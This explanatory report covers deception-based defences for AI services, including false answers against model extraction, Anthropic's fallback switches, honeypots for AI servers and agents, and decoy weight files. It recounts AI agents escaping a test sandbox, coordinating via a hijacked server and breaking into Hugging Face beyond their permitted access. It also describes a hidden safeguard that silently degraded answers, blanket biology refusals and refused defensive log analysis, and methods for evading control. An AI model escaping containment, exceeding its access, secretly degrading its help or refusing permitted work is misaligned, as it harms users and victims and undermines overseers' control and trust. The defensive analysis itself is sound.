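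Honest questions on sensitive subjects are a harder test. In a worked example, HoneyTrap puts the probability of malice at 9% when the user asks whether politicians should be accountable. Two turns later, it puts it at 55% when the user asks about learning from leaders whose impairments affected major decisions. The user in the example is building up to a defamatory article, but a history student could ask the same questions.

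### False answers against model extraction

In 2020, Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi proposed a defence called adaptive misinformation for image classifiers, models that assign labels to pictures. A thief who wants to copy a classifier usually doesn't have the pictures that its owner used for training. The thief sends other pictures and records the labels, and many of these pictures look unfamiliar to the model. The defence exploits this by mixing a true answer with a false one:

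answer = (1 − α) × true answer + α × false answer

The weight α (alpha) is close to 0 for familiar pictures and rises towards 1 for unfamiliar ones. In the researchers' tests, this lowered the accuracy of stolen copies by up to 40%, while accuracy for honest customers fell by less than 0.5%.

The method still gives wrong labels to customers with unusual pictures and correct labels to thieves with realistic ones. It also transfers poorly to chatbots, because customers ask them about almost anything, so an unfamiliar question is much weaker evidence of theft than an unfamiliar picture.

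*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives every user slightly altered text, so the company doesn't have to identify who is trying to copy its model. The method changes how the model chooses each word of its written reasoning, favouring words that would make the text less useful for training another model. The final answers should stay mostly correct, but weakening the copy further also makes the original model less accurate.

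Anthropic publicly disclosed its method when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It said that it had already found large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and that it would send requests its filters link to such attempts to a weaker model. As long as the filters work, a distiller can copy only the weaker model's answers. They don't always seem to work, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases up to August, mentions one illicit distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. None of these methods affects a thief who copies the weights file itself.

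### Trapdoors in image classifiers

In 2020, Shawn Shan and colleagues trained deliberate weaknesses, called trapdoors, into an image classifier as decoys for attackers who make tiny changes to a picture so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Programs find these changes by searching for the easiest way to move the model from one label to another, and the trapdoors were designed to be what the search finds first. Pictures that use a trapdoor produce a recognisable pattern of activity inside the model, so the defender can flag them.

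The trapdoor draws the attacker's search away from the model's natural weaknesses, but the protection comes from recognising the pictures that this search produces. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, broke the basic version in the same year, reducing its detection rate to 0% without making larger changes to the pictures. Shan's team had amended the defence by the time they published the final paper, so his attack only partly broke that version. Like honeypots with publicly known signs, the basic trapdoors failed against somebody who had studied them.

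### An open switch to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 is the clearest case of a company substituting one model for another. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use, but it has extra classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. The table combines the launch post with Anthropic's accompanying safety report, *System Card* (2026), which the company revised two days after the launch.

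| Subject of the request | At launch, 9 June 2026 | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 answers, with notice | The same |
| Biology and chemistry | Claude Opus 4.8 answers, with notice | The same |
| Suspected distillation | Claude Opus 4.8 answers, with notice | The same |
| Building frontier AI models | Fable 5 answers with reduced ability, without notice | Claude Opus 4.8 answers, with notice |

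Anthropic's apps switch models automatically. The company's explanation, quoted by Constellation Research, is that the app shows a notice, labels which model answered, and keeps the conversation on Opus until the user switches back. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default, with a reason and a category, but can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

This deflects the request without deception, because everybody can see that it has gone to a different target. Unlike an outdated server used as a decoy, Opus 4.8 is a real product that gives real answers. It gives a legitimate biologist a useful reply and limits an attacker to the help it can and will provide.

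Opus 4.8 can still help an attacker a lot, since it broke into most of the undefended web applications in tests by Roh and colleagues. On Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its safeguards performs about as well as Opus 4.8. The switch therefore removes the extra danger of the stronger model, and the remaining danger depends on the weaker model's safeguards.

The switch also inconveniences harmless users. Anthropic reported that it occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it affected some users more than others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Even "What is protein?" caused a switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An August update cut biology switches by about 85%. By then the fallback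 was a newer model, Opus 5, which still answered questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design.

On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a switch. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5. If the other attempts were unaffected, the score on the switched attempts fell by about 18 percentage points. A programmer who knows about the switch can rephrase the task or use another tool.

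### The hidden version

The safeguard for frontier AI development originally worked in secret. Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build powerful models without matching protections. The safeguard covered requests that included work on training systems for large models and AI chip design. Fortune (2026) reports that the model still responded to these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness", and that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The revised system card says that the method changes the model's capabilities while it runs, and that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

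Anthropic disclosed the policy only in the system card. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the launch post left this category out. A careful reader could know that some answers were deliberately worse, but not which ones. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the system card passage the day after the launch.

The estimate of 0.03% understates the effect on trust. Ready, a software developer, objects that ordinary companies now train small models and adapt existing ones, so the boundary of "frontier" work is unclear. A developer who gets bad advice can't tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem has no solution or a hidden restriction has taken effect. Every developer who works near the boundary faces this doubt, even if the safeguard never affects them.

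In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the open filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He objected to the hidden one, and Understanding AI quotes his view that a model which "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned".

Anthropic gave in the day after the launch. Willison quotes its explanation that it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, and that takes time. Zhao and colleagues make the same argument about refusals. Anthropic now accepts that users can probe the safeguard so that it can tell them the truth.

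### Comparing two accounts

A determined attacker may soon detect the deflection. If a service treats a suspicious account differently, the attacker can send the same questions from a new account, or to another company's model, and compare the answers. A single difference proves little, because language models vary their wording and sometimes make mistakes, but contradictory facts are more revealing.

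A secret switch to a weaker model is harder to notice, and the system card's scores give a rough estimate of how much testing it would take. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. A tester would need to run about 700 similar tasks per account for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The gap is wider on the hardest part of FrontierCode, another coding test, where Fable 5 passed 30.2% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 14.5%, so about 110 tasks per account would be enough.

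An AI company that wants to copy a model can easily run several hundred test tasks, but a small software firm probably won't. Secretly weakening a model may therefore deceive honest customers for longer than it deceives the attackers it is meant for.

If the switch depends only on the request, an attacker can't detect it by comparing accounts, because both get the weaker answer. The attacker can instead describe the same task in neutral words and see whether the result improves.

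Attackers can also test an answer directly. Someone who asks for attack code can run it on a practice machine and see within minutes that it fails, but a false laboratory procedure could take weeks to expose. Deception therefore works best on answers that are hard to check, but these false answers may also do the most harm to honest users who believe them.

### The case for plain refusal

A false answer to an honest user can cause real damage, while a refusal only takes up some of their time. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a drug is dangerous, and a filter wrongly flags the nurse as a poisoner. If the service refuses, the nurse looks the dose up elsewhere, but the nurse may act on a convincing false answer.

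A filter that gives false answers to suspected attackers could easily mislead more honest users than attackers. Suppose one in 1,000 requests on a sensitive subject is malicious, and the filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 malicious and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of the false answers go to honest users. These rates are assumptions, but attackers are rare among the users of a public service, so even an accurate filter will flag many innocent people.

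A false answer may also help an attacker. To be convincing, it has to stay on the subject and use the right terms, and some of its details may be true. An expert could discard the false parts and keep the rest. A refusal reveals much less, although it confirms that the filter detected the request.

Supporters of deception can argue that automated attacks rely on this confirmation. The PROACT results partly support them, since adding fake successes improved on every filter they were combined with. But the filter on answers achieved a similar reduction alone, without deceiving anyone.

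Fable 5's open safeguards have also held up fairly well. Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on nearly any request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread across many requests. A company with such records can slow or close an account that collects hundreds of refusals, which limits the feedback an attacker gets without giving false answers.

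Fake answers are easiest to justify against an account that sends thousands of variations on one forbidden request, because few customers do this. But safety researchers do, because they run the same programs as attackers to test how well a model resists. PROACT is designed to fool the judges in those programs, so an outside tester could report a jailbreak that never happened. The company would therefore have to exempt known testers or tell them about the defence.

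## Decoys around AI infrastructure and model weights

A public AI service depends on ordinary servers, passwords and files that customers never see, so a defender can place decoys among them without misleading honest users. The most valuable files hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters or records.

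### Honeypots posing as AI servers

Many people run open models on their own machines with Ollama, a free program that loads a model and answers requests over a network. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, and a search engine for internet-connected devices lists nearly 20,000 Ollama servers that anyone can reach. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) presents Ollure, a honeypot that looks like one of these servers but doesn't run a model.

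A simple version of Ollure gives fixed replies. A fuller version keeps track of what each visitor has done, so a model the visitor "downloads" appears in the list of models afterwards. The fuller version can also do sums and repeat a word on request. Both versions wait before answering, because real models are slow. The researchers timed a real Ollama server and copied its delays, including the wait of more than 50 seconds while it loads a model that isn't already in memory.

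Both versions of the honeypot ran in a commercial cloud and on a university network for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. The four honeypots received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

About 79% of the requests only asked for information such as the software version or the list of models. Most prompts were trivial too, such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?", which visitors probably send to check that a server works and to find out what its model can do. But the honeypots also recorded attacks:

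- **Stealing secrets.** Some requests gave a file path or an internal address in place of a model's name, to make the server reveal login keys or cloud credentials.
- **Using the machine.** Attackers hid code for mining cryptocurrency in the settings of a new model. Others sent prompts to expensive cloud models that an Ollama server can reach at its owner's cost.
- **Tampering with models.** In 29 attempts, a visitor gave a new model the name of an official one. Another 27 requests tried to add a text asking for a bitcoin donation.
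- **Extracting information.** Visitors asked the model for its hidden instructions, for passwords and for earlier conversations.

Nobody seems to have tried to steal the weights. Ollama can send a copy of a model to another server, and the honeypots received 24 requests to do this, but the requests named file paths and web addresses instead of any model the honeypots offered. Most models on Ollama servers are free to download, so this kind of honeypot reveals little about thieves who want a secret model.

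The number of requests does not reliably indicate the number of attackers. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single honeypot, 22% of the total. The simple version received more than twice as many requests as the fuller one, from about the same number of addresses. Elzer and colleagues link the difference to automated retries.

HIVE-AI, a honeypot by Yáñez and Tobón, imitates five AI services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. At one site, it collected 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. That is about 830 a day, close to the average of 870 for each Ollure honeypot. HIVE-AI focuses on analysing the attacks after they are recorded. A language model reads the records, which may contain instructions aimed at that model, so much of the design protects the analysis from manipulation.

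### Palisade's search for AI attackers

Ollure's records don't show whether a visitor is a person, a script or an AI agent. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, adapted the honeypot Cowrie to tell them apart. Its version shows visitors text containing prompt injections, which scripts ignore and people are unlikely to obey. The honeypot also measures response times, since an agent usually answers faster than a person can read and type.

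Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a May study on detecting AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, report that the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts by early 2026. It had found 14 possible agents, three of which passed both tests.

The true number is probably higher. The honeypot misses agents that ignore the planted instructions and people who use AI for only part of an attack. It mostly attracts bulk scanning, while capable agents may be working on more valuable targets. The count also predates the release of ARTEX.

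### Why these records don't measure protection

The honeypots show that attackers look for AI servers and what they try when they find one. They don't show that any live server escaped an attack, because someone who contacts a honeypot can contact a real server a second later with almost no extra effort.

Ollure also had no live server beside it to protect. An attacker choosing targets at random among 20,000 real servers and four decoys would hit a decoy first only 0.02% of the time. To measure how well decoys protect live servers, researchers would have to run similar servers with and without decoys and count the break-ins.

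A defender could also use the records to block every address that has contacted a honeypot. But 65% of the addresses in the Ollure study contacted only one of the four honeypots, so a blocklist built from one honeypot would have missed many of the visitors to the others. Such a list would also include harmless research scanners.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was using the test, called ExploitGym, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents ran on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

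OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned this server into a message board and then used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers and attacked it without any person telling them to.

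According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on 10 July, checked that they worked and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained administrator-level access to some of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Neither company lists model weights among what the agents took.

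Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it or OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the intrusion. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring and then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused this work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own machines. Defenders who want to analyse a honeypot's records with a language model may face the same refusals.

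The agents tested the credentials they found, so a planted one among the 14 would probably have raised an alarm on 10 July, a day before the break-in. Cox (2026), in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, lists eleven points in the two attacks, six at OpenAI and five at Hugging Face, where Tracebit's products could have detected the agents. The list is a vendor's analysis after the event, and Cox acknowledges that the agents might have avoided every canary.

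Someone also has to respond to an alarm. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. According to a passage that Cox quotes, Hugging Face's automated system rated its alert too low to call out the team on duty. Staff would have found it harder to dismiss an alert triggered by a credential that nobody should ever use.

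An agent that recognised a decoy could have used the message board to warn all the others, but an agent that mistook a false credential for a real one could have shared it there. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A false key in the same place might have caught them.

### OpenAI's advice and the laboratories' commitments

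Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton of OpenAI described the incident in early August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Cox quotes their advice to use honeytokens and other deception against hostile agents. An agent that finds a credential then has to consider whether using it will set off an alert, and "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker."

CounterCraft's *Deception Made OpenAI’s List of Countermeasures. Here’s Why* also reports that the speakers recommended deception. However, CounterCraft and Tracebit both sell deception products, and the news coverage emphasised other points. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) and SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) focus on the need for faster, more automated defence. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) highlights Dalton's warning that attackers will soon use groups of agents deliberately.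 Deception was therefore probably one of several recommendations and not the main one.

The advice is consistent with Tracebit's finding that a false report about canaries stopped some agents. The advice may work less well against agents like those in the incident, which rarely gave up and had very large computing budgets.

SANS, a security training organisation, summarises a post-mortem on the incident that similarly recommends planting false identities, credentials and package servers. According to the summary, agents cannot easily tell honeypots from real systems, but the tests by Cordeiro and colleagues showed that this depends on what the agent knows.

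OpenAI plans a narrower role for deception. It says in its technical report that it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, and it lists them with other detection measures. It doesn't say how many there will be or what they will imitate. OpenAI is also tightening access to model weights and has moved the research model's weights into restricted storage.

An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly capable models, included effective honeypots in a security standard. Such policies change between versions, so this is not evidence of what Anthropic uses now.

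Outsiders can't easily check a company's promise to use honeypots. Publishing the decoys' locations would help attackers avoid them, but without details, the promise could mean anything from two neglected files to thousands of well-maintained ones. An independent assessor could test the decoys confidentially, for instance by having a red team search for the model weights and counting how often the team triggers an alarm.

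### Recommendations for honeypots aimed at agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues make three recommendations about honeypots for AI attackers:

- Governments and philanthropists should fund public research on how to design these honeypots and how to recognise agents.
- Organisations that already run honeypots should start collecting data on agents, even if their estimates are rough.
- Governments and philanthropists should encourage companies to develop commercial products, for example by having governments buy them early.

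The last recommendation responds to a lack of demand. Most potential customers did not yet see attacks by agents as a near-term threat, though the Hugging Face incident, which happened after the study came out, may have changed some minds.

The study also suggests placing decoys near graphics processors, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, because an AI agent operating outside anyone's control would need computing power and money. Inside a company, decoys can reveal an AI agent that strays from its assigned task, perhaps because an outsider has hijacked it or an employee has reconfigured it.

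Mittelsteadt and colleagues value honeypots mainly as alarms and sources of information about attackers. They caution that honeypots catch only attackers who touch them, so an organisation can't rely on them alone. Costs range from a few thousand dollars for a simple ready-made honeypot to tens of millions for a large company's system.

They also expect almost no false alarms. That is more plausible inside a private network than on the open internet, where research scanners also contact honeypots.

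### A decoy weights file

Suppose an AI company stores the weights of its best model in a one-terabyte file and places nine decoys beside it, with similar names, sizes and dates. No employee or program has a reason to open a decoy, so reading one triggers an alarm. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest using decoy weight files to catch an AI system that tries to copy itself out of a company, and the same files could catch an outside thief.

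A thief who can't tell the files apart has a 90% chance of starting with a decoy. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours. If staff cut the connection ten minutes after the alarm, the thief leaves with 75 gigabytes of a useless file. If the alarm is off, the thief finishes the copy, discovers the deception and comes back for another file, so each decoy delays the thief by a few hours.

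The result depends heavily on the connection's speed. At 100 gigabits per second, each file takes only 80 seconds to copy, so the thief can copy seven of the ten before the staff respond and has a 70% chance of getting the real one. Limiting outgoing traffic would therefore protect the company as much as the decoys do.

The thief may also be able to identify the real file without copying it. Trained weights follow statistical patterns that random numbers lack, so a small sample could be enough to reject a crude decoy, although reading it sets off the alarm. The thief could avoid touching the decoys by checking the settings of the server that runs the model, which name the file it loads, or the access records, which may show that programs read one file regularly and never open the other nine.

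A thief who copies a weights file can load it onto rented graphics processors and ask it questions. If the company offers the real model to the public, the thief can send the same questions to the public service and compare the answers. Whether these tests expose a decoy depends on what the company put in it.

| Contents of the decoy | What happens when the thief runs it | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|
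| Random numbers | It produces gibberish at the first question | Nothing |
| A slightly altered open model | It answers fluently, but differently from the company's model | Nothing that wasn't already public |
| An older model made by the company | It answers well and in the company's usual style | A working private model |
| Random data posing as an encrypted file | It won't run without a key | Nothing |

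The last option works well if the company encrypts its real weights, because properly encrypted data looks random. A thief then can't tell a decoy from the real weights without also stealing the key, and the company can plant false keys. OpenAI reports that it began changing the keys for the research model's weights after the incident, which suggests it encrypts stored models.

Encryption and decoy files can help protect model weights in storage, but the server that runs the model normally has to decrypt the weights. An intruder who controls that server may be able to copy them from its memory without opening any file in storage.

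### An older model as bait

An older model from the same company is the most convincing decoy in the table because it works when a thief tests it. Telling it apart from the newest model could take hundreds of test tasks, as with the switch between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. But the thief still gets a real model, and the company can't take it back.

Claude Opus 4.8's weights would be risky bait, even though Anthropic has released stronger models since. A thief who had them could repeat the web attacks that Roh and colleagues tested, without Anthropic's filters, and could retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. There is some demand for such models, since Ollure received 501 requests to download open models already altered in this way.

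The file would also reveal how the company designs its models, including the number and size of their layers. And the thief could train another model on the stolen one's answers, without the account limits that hinder model extraction through a public service.

An older model used as bait therefore fails the requirement that a decoy's data be false, which is one of the conditions that separate an outdated decoy from a forgotten server. Openly switching users from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic does, is much safer because users receive only answers and the company can cut them off.

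### Stolen copies, insiders and suppliers

After the July attack, Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. A company whose weights have been stolen has no similar remedy, because changes to its own systems do not affect the thief's copy.

A control that works most of the time is therefore less useful for weights than for passwords. If decoys divert 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is

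1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

A single success is enough. An alarm improves these odds only if staff close the way in before the next attempt.

Decoys also do little against the people who work with the model. A researcher who loads the weights every week knows which file is real, even if the company carefully hides which files are decoys. Decoys may still catch an employee from another department who searches the storage system without knowing this. To stop a researcher who has legitimate access, the company needs other measures, such as requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights.

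An attacker who poisons a supplier doesn't have to search for anything, because the company brings the malicious software onto its live system. In one part of the July incident, agents replaced a trusted program in OpenAI's internal package store with their own version. OpenAI's test machines could have fetched and run it, although the company found no evidence that any did. The intrusion at Hugging Face began similarly, when the company's systems processed a malicious dataset.

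A nearby decoy would not have diverted either attack at that stage. Planted credentials can help later, if the malicious software searches the machine for passwords and tries the ones it finds. But software already running on the model's server may be able to read the weights directly, without a password.
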